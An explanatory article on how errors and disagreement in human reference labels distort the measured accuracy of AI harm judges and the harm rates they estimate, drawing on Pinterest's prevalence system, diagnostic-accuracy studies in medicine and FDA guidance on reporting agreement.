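# Imperfect human reference labels when validating an AI harm judge

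## Checking an AI harm judge against human labels

An AI harm judge is a model that decides whether a piece of content, or another AI model's output, is harmful. Online platforms use such judges to screen posts, and AI developers use them to score safety tests, because both have far more material than people could review. Judges make mistakes, so their users have people label a sample of the same items and count how often the judge's verdict matches the human label. This human label, called the reference label, is treated as the correct answer. But people also make mistakes and disagree about what counts as harm, so a mismatch can be the human's error, and the judge and the human can both be wrong when they agree.

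The judge's accuracy matters because the reported harm rates depend on it. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested whether a cautionary prompt makes AI models give fewer overconfident answers to medical questions. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano scored the answers, the share rated unsafe fell by 24.7 percentage points. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same answers by the same rubric, the share fell by 13.1 points.

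### A working case: Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the image-sharing platform Pinterest runs a harm judge every day. The system estimates prevalence, the share of a day's user views that went to content violating a given policy, so a violating image counts in proportion to its views. User reports are a poor substitute because many people never report what they see, some go looking for the banned content, and rare categories yield too few reports to track.

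Each day the system draws a random sample of the items that users viewed. The draw favors items with many views and items that Pinterest's existing safety models score as risky, since a plain random sample would contain very few violations. A large language model that processes text and images receives each sampled item, along with a policy description that specialists have reviewed. It returns a verdict, a short reason and a confidence level. The system uses the verdicts to estimate the day's prevalence of violations with a 95% confidence interval, weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection to correct for the uneven sampling. It alerts staff when the weekly figure moves by more than a set amount. Pinterest could produce such figures monthly or quarterly with human reviewers. The model's labels cost about 95% less, and the system handles over a million items a day.

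No person looks at most of those verdicts, so confidence in them depends on the check against human labels. Before a new metric launches, the model must reach a minimum quality on a "gold set" that policy specialists have labeled, and its prevalence figure must stay within a set distance of the figure from a majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people label a random part of the daily sample and specialists keep refreshing the gold set. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, a companion paper by Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), explains how specialists label the gold set and then make a further decision to settle the final labels, which Pinterest treats as ground truth. The set is small because the specialists' time is expensive.

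### The two-by-two table

All the usual measures of a judge's accuracy can be calculated from one small table. The example here uses an invented sample of 400 items and assumes, for now, that the human labels contain no mistakes.

| | Human label: harmful | Human label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 18 | 19 | 37 |
| Judge passes | 2 | 361 | 363 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

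The harm rate, π, is the true share of harmful items, which is here 20 of 400, or 5%. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful items that a rater flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless items that a rater passes. The judge's sensitivity, Se_J, is 18/20 = 90%, and its specificity, Sp_J, is 361/380 = 95%.

A judge this good still gives a bad estimate of the harm rate. It flags 37 items, 9.25% of the sample, when only 5% are harmful. The harmless group is so large that a 5% error rate within it produces more false alarms (19) than there are true detections (18). With q for the share that the judge flags, the general formula is

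q = π · Se_J + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_J).

Pinterest keeps its prevalence levels confidential, but Dobi and colleagues work through an example with a harm rate of 0.1% and a judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views. Out of a million views, 1,000 are violating, and the judge catches 900 of them. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless views, so measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms. It also keeps in reserve a correction that uses the judge's error rates, which are themselves measured against human labels.

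Raw agreement is the simplest summary of the table and can be badly misleading. Judge and human agree on 18 + 361 = 379 items, or 94.75%. A useless judge that passed everything would agree on 380. When harm is rare, agreement on harmless items swamps the total, a point that Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) derive in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

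κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected if each rater kept their own flagging rate but labeled at random. Here both would flag an item with probability 0.0925 × 0.05 and both would pass it with probability 0.9075 × 0.95, so p_e is about 0.867 and kappa is about 0.61. Perfect agreement gives 1. The judge that passes everything gets 0. Kappa treats the two raters alike, however: swap judge and human and the number stays the same. A low kappa does not reveal which of them was wrong.

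### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers face this situation whenever they evaluate a new test, and they have standard terms for it. The definitions below follow *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy.

| Term in medicine | Meaning | Counterpart for a harm judge |
|---|---|---|
| Index test | The test under evaluation | The judge |
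| Target condition | What the test is expected to detect | Harm, as the policy defines it |
| Reference standard | The best available method of establishing whether the condition is present | The procedure that yields the reference labels |

Bossuyt and colleagues reserve "gold standard" for a reference standard that is free of error. By that definition, Pinterest's gold set is a reference standard but not a gold standard, because specialists can be wrong. Afrasyab applies the medical scheme to an AI judge, with GPT-5.4-nano as the index test and three physicians, who could not see its verdicts, as the reference standard. The judge flagged every answer that the majority of physicians called unsafe (100% sensitivity), but it also flagged 45% of those they called safe (55% specificity).

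The target condition is less simple than it appears in the table, because a harm label is correct or incorrect only relative to a particular version of a policy. When Pinterest revises a policy, as Tian and colleagues describe, specialists relabel the gold set under the new guidelines, and some unchanged items go from permitted to violating.

Studies of diagnostic accuracy conventionally assume that the reference standard is 100% accurate, so they count every disagreement as an error by the test being evaluated. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers compared chest CT scans against a single PCR test and found a specificity of only 25%. PCR can miss early infections, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been sick patients whom the scan had correctly identified. Reference-standard bias is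 the resulting gap between a test's true accuracy and its apparent accuracy, which is computed as if the reference were correct.

Work on AI judges often assumes that the human labels are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for the judge's errors, but defines those errors against a human-evaluated "true label". *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human label is wrong, the calculation gives the judge's agreement with the annotator, not its accuracy. The judge's apparent accuracy can then be too low or too high, depending largely on whether the judge and the human err on the same items.

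### Four faults in human labels

Human labels go wrong for different reasons, and the reasons call for different repairs. Four of them matter most for harm.

The simplest labeling error is a slip. For example, a reviewer near the end of a shift passes forty holiday photos in a row, then passes the forty-first, which advertises stolen bank cards. The same reviewer would flag it the next morning. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) attributes this kind of random disagreement to momentary inattention or fatigue. Some of the people whom Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* also described labeling by keyword instead of reading closely. The resulting errors are less random than slips, because two reviewers who rely on the same keyword will make the same mistake.

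Reviewers who lack relevant expertise tend to repeat the same errors. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent to give a toddler a dangerous dose of a painkiller. A reviewer without medical training sees a calm, well-organized answer and passes it, and would pass it again next week. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, class this as a stable difference between annotators, separate from one person's occasional lapses.

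A guideline can be unclear, or reviewers can all misread it in the same way. Suppose a policy bans "the sale of weapons" and an advertisement offers a kit of parts for building a gun. If the guideline is unclear about kits, half the reviewers may flag the advertisement and half may pass it. If a trainer has told everyone that only finished guns count, they will all pass it, even though the policy's writers meant to include kits. Measuring agreement between reviewers would reveal only the first problem. Tian and colleagues therefore track both kappa between reviewers and correctness against the gold set, and interpret high consistency with low correctness as a sign that reviewers share a misunderstanding of the policy. This works only if the specialists who made the gold set do not share that misunderstanding.

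Finally, reviewers can reasonably disagree, which is a fault in the labels only if one expects a single right answer. For example, a user asks a chatbot for a comic insult and receives a joke about their weight. One reviewer considers it harmless because the user asked for it, while another still considers it demeaning. Both understand the guideline and would give the same answer next month. Such cases seem to be common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared AI answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those. Preferences are not harm labels, but *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports a study by Sandri and colleagues which found that subjectivity was also the main source of disagreement about offensive language.

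Real items do not come already sorted into these groups, and other researchers define the groups differently. Harvey and colleagues, for instance, add "impossibility" for items that lack the information needed to decide, such as a cropped screenshot of an argument. They also cite research in which managers treated all low-agreement labels as errors, rejected the work and refused to pay for it. Rejecting the work does not fix the problem when the cause is an ambiguous instruction. One simple way to tell a slip from a settled opinion is to give the same person the same item again after some time. The person will usually correct a slip but will repeat a settled opinion. Of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research, only 56 report such a test.

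### Why more labels cure slips and not misreadings

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect more labels for each item and take the majority. This works very well against slips, because reviewers usually slip on different items and can outvote each other's errors. If each reviewer independently slips on 10% of items, the majority label is wrong on 2.8% of items with three reviewers and 0.9% with five.

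The arithmetic assumes that reviewers make errors independently, and a misread guideline removes that independence. If every reviewer wrongly believes that gun kits are allowed, the majority will be wrong however many of them vote. Pavlou and colleagues state the general principle that random error balances out on repetition but bias does not. Missing expertise can be worse still, because adding reviewers from the same pool can make the majority more likely to be wrong. If 70% of the available reviewers would pass the dangerous painkiller dose, a single reviewer is wrong 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 78% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 84% of the time. When reviewers reasonably disagree, extra labels help measure how opinion divides, but they do not reveal a correct answer.

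Evidence from labeling suggests that both kinds of error are present. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, a majority vote of three human reviewers had a sensitivity 3.3 points higher than a single reviewer in one policy area and 2.8 points higher in another, scored against specialists' labels. Voting therefore removed some of the single reviewer's errors, but Pinterest does not publish the absolute rates, so the number that remained is unknown. Chew and colleagues analyzed 500 language-understanding items that four annotators had labeled and then re-examined two months later. Errors, counted as departures from the consensus label, varied more across items than across annotators, and ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. The task was not harm labeling, and the odds figure is probably inflated because the researchers identified ambiguity partly from the annotations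 themselves. Still, when errors are concentrated on particular items, several people are likely to get the same item wrong, so a majority vote helps less than a calculation assuming independent errors implies.

Researchers who accept that their reference labels are imperfect can respond in five broad ways. The first is to report how often the judge agrees with the human labels and claim nothing more. The second is to build a better reference, using expert panels, adjudication or a fixed rule for combining several labels. The third is to measure how often the humans err and correct the judge's score for it. The fourth is to infer the hidden true label with a statistical model that treats both human and AI labels as noisy measurements of it. The fifth is to drop the assumption that every item has a single right label and compare the judge with the range of verdicts that reasonable people reach.

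## How errors in human labels distort a judge's measured accuracy

The invented sample in the previous section gave the judge a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, assuming the human labels were all correct. Suppose instead that the human reviewer flags 85% of the harmful items (Se_H) and passes 97% of the harmless ones (Sp_H), while the judge and the 5% harm rate stay the same. The judge's measured sensitivity would then be 55.9% if judge and reviewer err independently, but 100% if they make the same mistakes as often as their error rates allow.

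### When judge and human err independently

The simplest assumption about two imperfect raters is conditional independence, which means that their errors are unrelated among items with the same true status. Under this assumption, if the judge catches 90% of harmful items overall, it catches 90% of those the human caught and 90% of those the human missed. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, considers the assumption reasonable when two tests work by different mechanisms.

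Take 40,000 items, of which 2,000 are harmful. Under conditional independence they divide as follows.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human flags, judge flags | 1,530 | 57 | 1,587 |
| Human flags, judge passes | 170 | 1,083 | 1,253 |
| Human passes, judge flags | 270 | 1,843 | 2,113 |
| Human passes, judge passes | 30 | 35,017 | 35,047 |

Someone who scores the judge against the human labels sees only the last column. The human flagged 1,587 + 1,253 = 2,840 items, and the judge flagged 1,587 of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 55.9%. The human passed 37,160 items, and the judge passed 35,047 of them, so its apparent specificity is 94.3%.

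The general formulas follow the same steps. The human flags a share π · Se_H of all items correctly and a share (1 − π)(1 − Sp_H) wrongly. Independence means that the judge flags a fraction Se_J of the first group and a fraction 1 − Sp_J of the second. Dividing what both flag by what the human flags gives

apparent sensitivity = [π · Se_J · Se_H + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_J)(1 − Sp_H)] / [π · Se_H + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_H)].

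The same reasoning for the items that both raters pass gives

apparent specificity = [π(1 − Se_J)(1 − Se_H) + (1 − π) · Sp_J · Sp_H] / [π(1 − Se_H) + (1 − π) · Sp_H].

Sherwin derives both formulas in terms of patient counts and shows that they match what the statisticians Gart and Buck had called co-positivity and co-negativity. Those older names are more accurate than "sensitivity" and "specificity" because they refer only to agreement between two tests.

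In the table, 1,253 items count as misses by the judge, but 1,083 of them (86%) were harmless, so the judge was right to pass them and the human labels were wrong. The scoring also counts 87 of the judge's errors as correct because the human made the same errors. Both flagged 57 harmless items and passed 30 harmful ones.

### Why human false alarms do most of the damage

The human's false-alarm rate is only 3%, while the human misses 15% of harmful items. Yet the false alarms cause nearly all of the fall in apparent sensitivity. The formula is easier to read as a weighted average. Of the 2,840 items that the human flagged, 1,700 (59.9%) are truly harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those. The other 40.1% are harmless, and the judge flags 5% of those. The average is

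0.599 × 90% + 0.401 × 5% = 55.9%.

Harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, so a 3% error rate in labeling them produces 1,140 harmless items wrongly labeled harmful. These make up two-fifths of the items labeled harmful, which are the ones used to measure the judge's sensitivity.

Human misses do not, on their own, distort the judge's measured sensitivity if human and judge errors are independent, because the harmful items the human flags are then no easier or harder for the judge than the ones the human misses. A reviewer who still missed 15% of harmful items but raised no false alarms would therefore measure the judge's sensitivity correctly, at 90%. A reviewer who missed nothing but kept the 3% false-alarm rate would measure it at 59.1%. Even if the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, with the original 15% of misses, the measured sensitivity would be only 74.5%. When harm is rare, rechecking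 the items reviewers flagged therefore improves the sensitivity estimate far more than searching for harmful items they missed.

Apparent specificity barely moves, because the human-passed group is 99.2% harmless. The missed harmful items are too few to matter.

The weighted average also explains why apparent sensitivity changes with the harm rate. In the next table, only π varies, and the judge and the human stay the same.

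| True harm rate | Share of human flags that are correct | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.8% | 7.3% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 22.3% | 23.9% | 94.9% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 94.3% |
| 10% | 75.9% | 69.5% | 93.6% |
| 20% | 87.6% | 79.5% | 91.8% |
| 50% | 96.6% | 87.1% | 83.6% |

With perfect labels, every row would read 90% and 95%. People often prefer sensitivity and specificity because they do not depend on how common the condition is. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) reports simulations in which this advantage disappears once the reference contains errors. A developer who tests a harm judge on a set in which half the items are harmful will report a sensitivity of 87%. A platform that uses the same judge and equally skilled reviewers on live traffic with 1% harm will report 24%. The two teams could easily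 conclude that the judge had failed to transfer to real content, even though its true accuracy is the same in both settings.

Under conditional independence, label errors can lower the judge's apparent sensitivity and specificity but cannot raise them, as long as the judge flags harmful items more often than harmless ones. Apparent sensitivity is a weighted average of Se_J and the judge's false-alarm rate, so it cannot exceed Se_J. Apparent specificity is likewise a weighted average of Sp_J and the judge's miss rate, so it cannot exceed Sp_J.

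### When judge and human make the same mistakes

Errors by the human reviewer and the AI judge are not independent when some items are hard for both. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) explains how this happens in medicine. Patients with mild or early disease tend to test negative on both the new test and the reference, and healthy patients whose condition resembles the disease tend to test positive on both. Kohn and colleagues consider such shared errors more common than independent ones. Similarly, the reviewer and the judge may both miss a threat in coded slang, or both flag a news report that quotes a threat. A later section examines the evidence on whether human and AI raters share mistakes.

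The formulas need one extra term for each group of items. Let c₁ be the amount by which the chance that both raters flag a harmful item exceeds Se_J · Se_H, the chance under independence. Let c₀ be the corresponding excess for harmless items, where independence gives (1 − Sp_J)(1 − Sp_H). Statisticians call these terms covariances. With r for the share of items that the human flags,

apparent sensitivity = [π(Se_J · Se_H + c₁) + (1 − π)((1 − Sp_J)(1 − Sp_H) + c₀)] / r

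apparent specificity = [π((1 − Se_J)(1 − Se_H) + c₁) + (1 − π)(Sp_J · Sp_H + c₀)] / (1 − r).

Positive covariances raise both figures. The covariances are bounded because two raters cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes. The human flags 85% of harmful items and the judge flags 90%, so at most 85% can be flagged by both, which caps c₁ at 0.85 − 0.765 = 0.085. At most 3% of harmless items can be flagged by both, which caps c₀ at 0.03 − 0.0015 = 0.0285.

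At those caps, the judge flags all 1,700 harmful items that the human caught and repeats all 1,140 of the human's false alarms, so its apparent sensitivity is 2,840/2,840 = 100%. It also flags 860 of the 37,160 items that the human passed, so its apparent specificity is 97.7%. The judge still misses 200 harmful items, but the scoring counts them as correct passes because the human missed them too.

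Shared false alarms again raise apparent sensitivity more than shared misses do. Raising only c₁ (shared misses) to its cap increases apparent sensitivity from 55.9% to 61.9%, while raising only c₀ (shared false alarms) to its cap increases it to 94.0%.

Between the extremes, apparent sensitivity and specificity can be wrong in opposite directions. With both covariances at half their maximums, the judge's apparent sensitivity is 77.9%, which is too low, and its apparent specificity is 96.0%, which is too high. Apparent specificity rises above its true value once the covariances reach about 20% of their maximums, and apparent sensitivity does so at about 77%. Covariances can also be negative, which happens when the human and the judge make the same mistakes less often than chance would predict. If negative covariances are included, a judge with a true sensitivity of 90% can have an apparent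 sensitivity anywhere from 52.8% to 100% against this one reviewer.

Foody simulated a similar pair of cases, in which a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity is scored against a reference with 90% sensitivity and specificity. Of 1,000 cases, 100 are truly positive, but the reference labels 180 positive. If the errors are independent, the classifier agrees on 90 of those 180, for an apparent sensitivity of 50%. If the classifier also makes every error the reference makes, it agrees on 170, for 94%. Foody also tested a classifier no better than a coin toss against a reference with 30% of its labels wrong, where the classifier shared all of those errors. The classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for coin-tossing and 1 for perfect agreement with the reference, reached 0.65. A high score against an unreliable reference is therefore weak evidence that a judge works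 at all, unless there is reason to think its errors are independent of the reference's.

When a judge shares the human's errors, it can appear more accurate than a better judge. Suppose a second judge is worse on both counts, with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 93%, but its errors overlap with the human's as far as possible. It appears to score 96.5% and 95.9%, while the better judge appears to score 55.9% and 94.3% if its errors are independent. This could happen if developers had trained the second judge to imitate the same reviewers. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference had a fairly limited effect on the estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests. Strong bias arose only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with those of the reference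 and the other's were not.

### Medical cases in both directions

Medicine offers real cases of bias in each direction, although some are firmer than others.

An example of underestimation comes from the IQCODE, a questionnaire in which someone who knows an older person well reports signs of cognitive decline. *MetaBayesDTA*, an article on software for pooling studies of test accuracy, reanalyzed data on the questionnaire without assuming that the reference tests were perfect. It estimated a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 77%. An earlier analysis that assumed a perfect reference had estimated sensitivity about 3 points lower and specificity 11 points lower. However, the reanalysis assumed conditional independence, which allows a correction only to raise the estimates, so the data helped determine the size of the underestimate but not its direction.

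The clearest example of overestimation is a test for whooping cough. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 212 patients with a severe cough, 27 of whom had the disease according to a combination of blood tests, bacterial culture and PCR, which detects the bacterium's genetic material. PCR was positive in 10 of the 27, a true sensitivity of 37%. Culture, the traditional reference, was positive in only 8 patients. PCR was positive in 5 of those 8, so its apparent sensitivity was 62.5%. Culture almost never gives a false positive, so comparing PCR with culture would have given roughly the right sensitivity if the two tests had missed patients independently. But the patients whom culture could detect were also easier for PCR to detect, so the comparison overestimated PCR's sensitivity. The size of the overestimate is very uncertain because only 8 cultures were positive.

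The same study also underestimated specificity. PCR correctly identified 5 patients whom culture had missed, but the comparison with culture counted them as false positives. Specificity therefore appeared to be 199/204, or 97.5%, although the investigators had good reason to believe that PCR gave no false positives. The COVID-19 study that compared chest CT with a single PCR test may have made the same two errors. Pavlou and colleagues report that its investigators thought the scan's 97% sensitivity might be too high and its specificity too low.

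Shared errors are especially likely when the test and the reference use the same method. *Serology for visceral leishmaniasis* (Freire, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2023) compared manufacturers' accuracy figures with published studies of blood tests for a parasitic disease. One manufacturer checked its antibody test against another antibody test of the same type and reported 100% sensitivity. An outside study that looked for the parasite itself found 78.8%. Part of that gap may instead come from patient selection, because manufacturers tend to choose clear-cut patients. The pattern also does not always hold. Another manufacturer used a reference of the same type as its own test and reported a sensitivity above 99%, and an outside study with a different reference found 100% in 40 patients.

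Dentistry provides the closest parallel to a harm judge. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference label either came from a person who had read the same image as the AI or had no traceable origin. One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3% against people reading the same images, but 47.9% against three-dimensional scans read by people who did not know the system's results. This could happen because ordinary dental X-rays miss much of the disease. Judged against tissue samples, a single X-ray view revealed 27% of diseased roots, while the three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. When the disease leaves no visible trace on the X-ray, the AI and the human reader both miss it, and the shared miss counts as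 agreement.

Alkhattab and Bokhary use the two sensitivities as an illustration, and differences between the evaluations could explain some of the gap. They also warn that a study based on same-image labels cannot establish the direction of its own bias, because that depends on how the AI's errors relate to the reader's. Harm judges usually face the same problem, because the judge and the reviewer read the same post under the same policy. Neither sees what the post leaves out, such as a history of harassment between two users.

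### From a biased accuracy figure to a biased harm rate

In the running example, the judge flags q = 9.25% of items instead of the true 5%. A standard correction for this overcount, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, subtracts the judge's false-positive rate and rescales:

π = [q − (1 − Sp_J)] / [Se_J − (1 − Sp_J)].

With the judge's true error rates, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 5%, the correct answer. In practice the team knows only the apparent rates. Under independence these are a sensitivity of 55.88% and a false-positive rate of 5.69%, and the correction gives

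(0.0925 − 0.0569) / (0.5588 − 0.0569) = 7.1%.

This is exactly the share of items that the human flags, 2,840 out of 40,000. The match is an identity, and it takes two lines to prove. Let a be the apparent sensitivity, the share of human-flagged items that the judge flags, and let b be the apparent false-positive rate, the share of human-passed items that the judge flags. Every item is one or the other, so the judge's total must be

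q = r · a + (1 − r) · b.

Solving for r gives r = (q − b) / (a − b), which is the correction formula using apparent rates. The proof requires only that a and b differ and that all the figures describe the same population. It assumes nothing about independence or how good either rater is. With fully shared errors, a is 100%, b is 2.3%, and r is again 7.1%.

So the correction removes the judge's disagreements with the human and leaves the human's own errors untouched. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the size of what remains, which in the notation used here is

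r − π = (1 − π)(1 − Sp_H) − π(1 − Se_H).

In the running example, false alarms add 2.85 percentage points to the human-flagged share and misses remove 0.75, so the share is 2.1 points too high. The two kinds of error would cancel at a harm rate of 16.7%, and above that the share would be too low. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the same reviewer would flag 3.1% of items, 31 times the true figure. Running the judge on millions more items, or collecting more labels from equally accurate reviewers, would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

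In the running example, the correction happens to improve the estimate, since 7.1% is closer to the true 5% than 9.25% is. With a less careful reviewer, it would make the estimate worse. If the human wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items, the human-flagged share would be 13.75%, and the correction would raise the estimate from 9.25% to 13.75%. Recovering the true 5% requires separate information about how often the human errs, and the section on correcting the judge's score explains how to use it.

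If a team measures the judge's error rates once and then applies them for months, the identity stops holding when the harm rate π changes, because the apparent error rates depend on π. The table below assumes independent errors and a correction based on the apparent rates at 5% harm.

| True harm rate later | Share a human would flag | "Corrected" harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| 4% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
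| 5% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 15.6% |

Each one-point change in the true rate moves the corrected figure by about 1.7 points, so the method exaggerates trends. If harm fell from 5% to 1%, a platform would report a fall from 7.1% to 0.3%. Below a true rate of about 0.8%, the formula returns a negative number. Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the errors overlapped fully, the corrected figure at 1% harm would be 3.6%, and the platform would understate its progress.

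## Treating the human verdict as the standard and reporting agreement

In the running example, 5% of items are harmful, but the standard correction for the judge's errors gives 7.1%, the share that the human reviewer would flag. That figure is wrong only if the human label is meant to record something beyond the reviewers' own opinion. No independent test can settle whether an item is harmful, and for some purposes the reviewers' opinion is what a team needs to know. Suppose a platform has always relied on its reviewers to decide which posts to remove and wants a model to take over. It needs to know whether the model would make the same decisions. If the policy means whatever trained reviewers take it to mean, 7.1% is the right answer and needs no further correction. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) take this position in *AltRA-Test* on tasks such as rating the quality of AI answers. They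 argue that human judgment defines the correct label because answer quality, unlike whether a program runs, has no independent test.

The argument works best for items on which informed people differ, such as the comic insult that a user requested. It works badly for reviewers' mistakes, since no platform would consider an advertisement for stolen bank cards acceptable because a tired reviewer passed it. The target therefore has to be the verdict that qualified people would give under stated conditions, and the choice of conditions can change the answer a great deal. In the running example, one reviewer flags 7.1% of items, while a majority vote of three equally accurate reviewers who err independently would flag 4.9%. A team that adopts this view therefore has to specify who the reviewers are, how many vote and what instructions they follow.

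### What recent corrections for judge error estimate

Two statistical methods published in 2026 take the human label as the target. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test to certify that a language model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, α. People label a small sample of the model's outputs. The judge labels the same sample and a much larger one. The small sample gives the judge's apparent sensitivity, a, and its apparent false-positive rate, b. If the model's failure rate were exactly α, the judge would flag a share

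α′ = b + (a − b) · α.

The model passes only if the judge flags clearly less than this in the large sample. For a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model, the flagged share must be below

α′ − 1.645 · √[α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² · a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − α)² · b(1 − b)/n₀].

Here n_J is the size of the large sample, and people labeled n₁ outputs as failures and n₀ as acceptable. The three terms under the root account for chance variation in the share of outputs the judge flags, in a, and in b.

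Feng and colleagues guarantee, for finite samples, that a model whose failure rate is at or above the limit will pass no more often than the chosen risk. They treat the human labels as ground truth when defining the failure rate, and their formula has no term for human error. Suppose the limit is 5% and 6% of outputs are truly harmful. If the reviewers miss 30% of the harmful outputs and never label a harmless one harmful, they will label 4.2% of outputs harmful. With enough data, the test would almost always certify the model despite its true failure rate of 6%.

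Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare ways of estimating a rate. Their target is the average human label, which they describe as representing the latent truth. One candidate is the Rogan–Gladen correction from the previous section. Another is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which starts from the share that the judge flags in the large sample and subtracts the judge's average excess over the human labels in the small one. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and gives the judge's evidence an adjustable weight λ:

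estimate = human-flagged share (small sample) + λ · [judge-flagged share (large sample) − judge-flagged share (small sample)].

PPI is unbiased at any sample size, and so is PPI++ if the weight is independent of the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction is unbiased only in the limit of large samples. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest large-sample variance of any regular estimator.

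Their variance formulas can be applied to the running example, with 1,000 human labels and 100,000 further items that only the judge has labeled.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error (percentage points) | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.1% | 1.6 | 3.9% to 10.3% |
| PPI | 7.1% | 0.9 | 5.3% to 8.9% |
| Human labels alone | 7.1% | 0.8 | 5.5% to 8.7% |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 7.1% | 0.7 | 5.7% to 8.5% |

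PPI does slightly worse here than ignoring the judge, because this judge and this reviewer disagree too often. The best method is an improvement for a team that wants the reviewers' rate, but its extra precision is misleading for a team that wants the true harm rate. Only the Rogan–Gladen interval includes the true rate of 5%, and only because it is so wide.

### The FDA's rule for tests without a reference standard

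The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same choice with diagnostic tests, which it reviews before companies can sell them. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends that the claims made about a new test depend on what the test is compared with. These recommendations are not legally binding.

| Situation | Recommendation |
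|---|---|
| A reference standard is available | Use it, and report sensitivity and specificity |
| A reference standard exists, but using it on everyone is impractical | Use it on some subjects and adjust the estimates |
| No reference standard exists, but experts could construct one | Construct it independently of the new test's results, then report sensitivity and specificity |
| No reference standard exists, and experts cannot construct one | Report agreement |

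In the last situation, the calculations are the same but the measures have different names. The share of the comparison test's positives that are also positive on the new test is called "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity, and the corresponding share of negatives is called "negative percent agreement" instead of specificity. Under this rule, the judge in the running example has a positive percent agreement of 55.9% with the reviewer and a negative percent agreement of 94.3%.

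The FDA insists on the different names because two tests can agree and both be wrong. In its worked example, a new test and an older one give the same result for 211 of 220 people, but both are wrong about 7 of them. The new test is also more accurate than the older one, with a true sensitivity of 86.3% against 78.4% and a true specificity of 99.4% against 97.6%. Someone who saw only the agreement figures, 90.9% and 97.2%, could not tell that the new test is better. Poor agreement can mean that the new test is worse than the old one or better, and no statistical method can determine which from the agreement figures alone.

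Agreement figures are also easy to misread, partly because they depend on which rater is the reference. The judge flags 55.9% of the items that the reviewer flags, but the reviewer flags only 42.9% of the items that the judge flags. Like apparent sensitivity, agreement figures also change with how common the condition is. In the FDA's example, positive percent agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8% when the number of healthy people quadruples. Because overall agreement and kappa can mislead, the guidance discourages reporting them alone. It recommends publishing the full two-by-two table, a description of the comparison method, and positive and negative percent agreement with confidence intervals.

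To apply the rule to harm judges, a team must decide which human labels count as a reference standard. The FDA defines a reference standard as the best available method, which is the usual definition in medicine, and leaves the choice of method to opinion and practice in the field. Pinterest's policy specialists could reasonably qualify, but a single crowd worker could not if specialists were available. So a team might properly report "sensitivity" against specialists and only "agreement" against crowd workers, even though specialists also make mistakes.

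### Human–human agreement as a bar

Even a competent person might score no higher than the judge's positive percent agreement of 55.9%. Many teams therefore measure how well people agree with one another and use that as the benchmark for the judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for example, reports a kappa of 0.71 between judge and humans, against 0.76 between humans. The next table shows the same comparison for the running example, assuming that everyone errs independently.

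| Compared with the reviewer | Positive percent agreement | Negative percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second, equally accurate reviewer | 52.1% | 96.3% | 0.48 |
| The judge | 55.9% | 94.3% | 0.44 |
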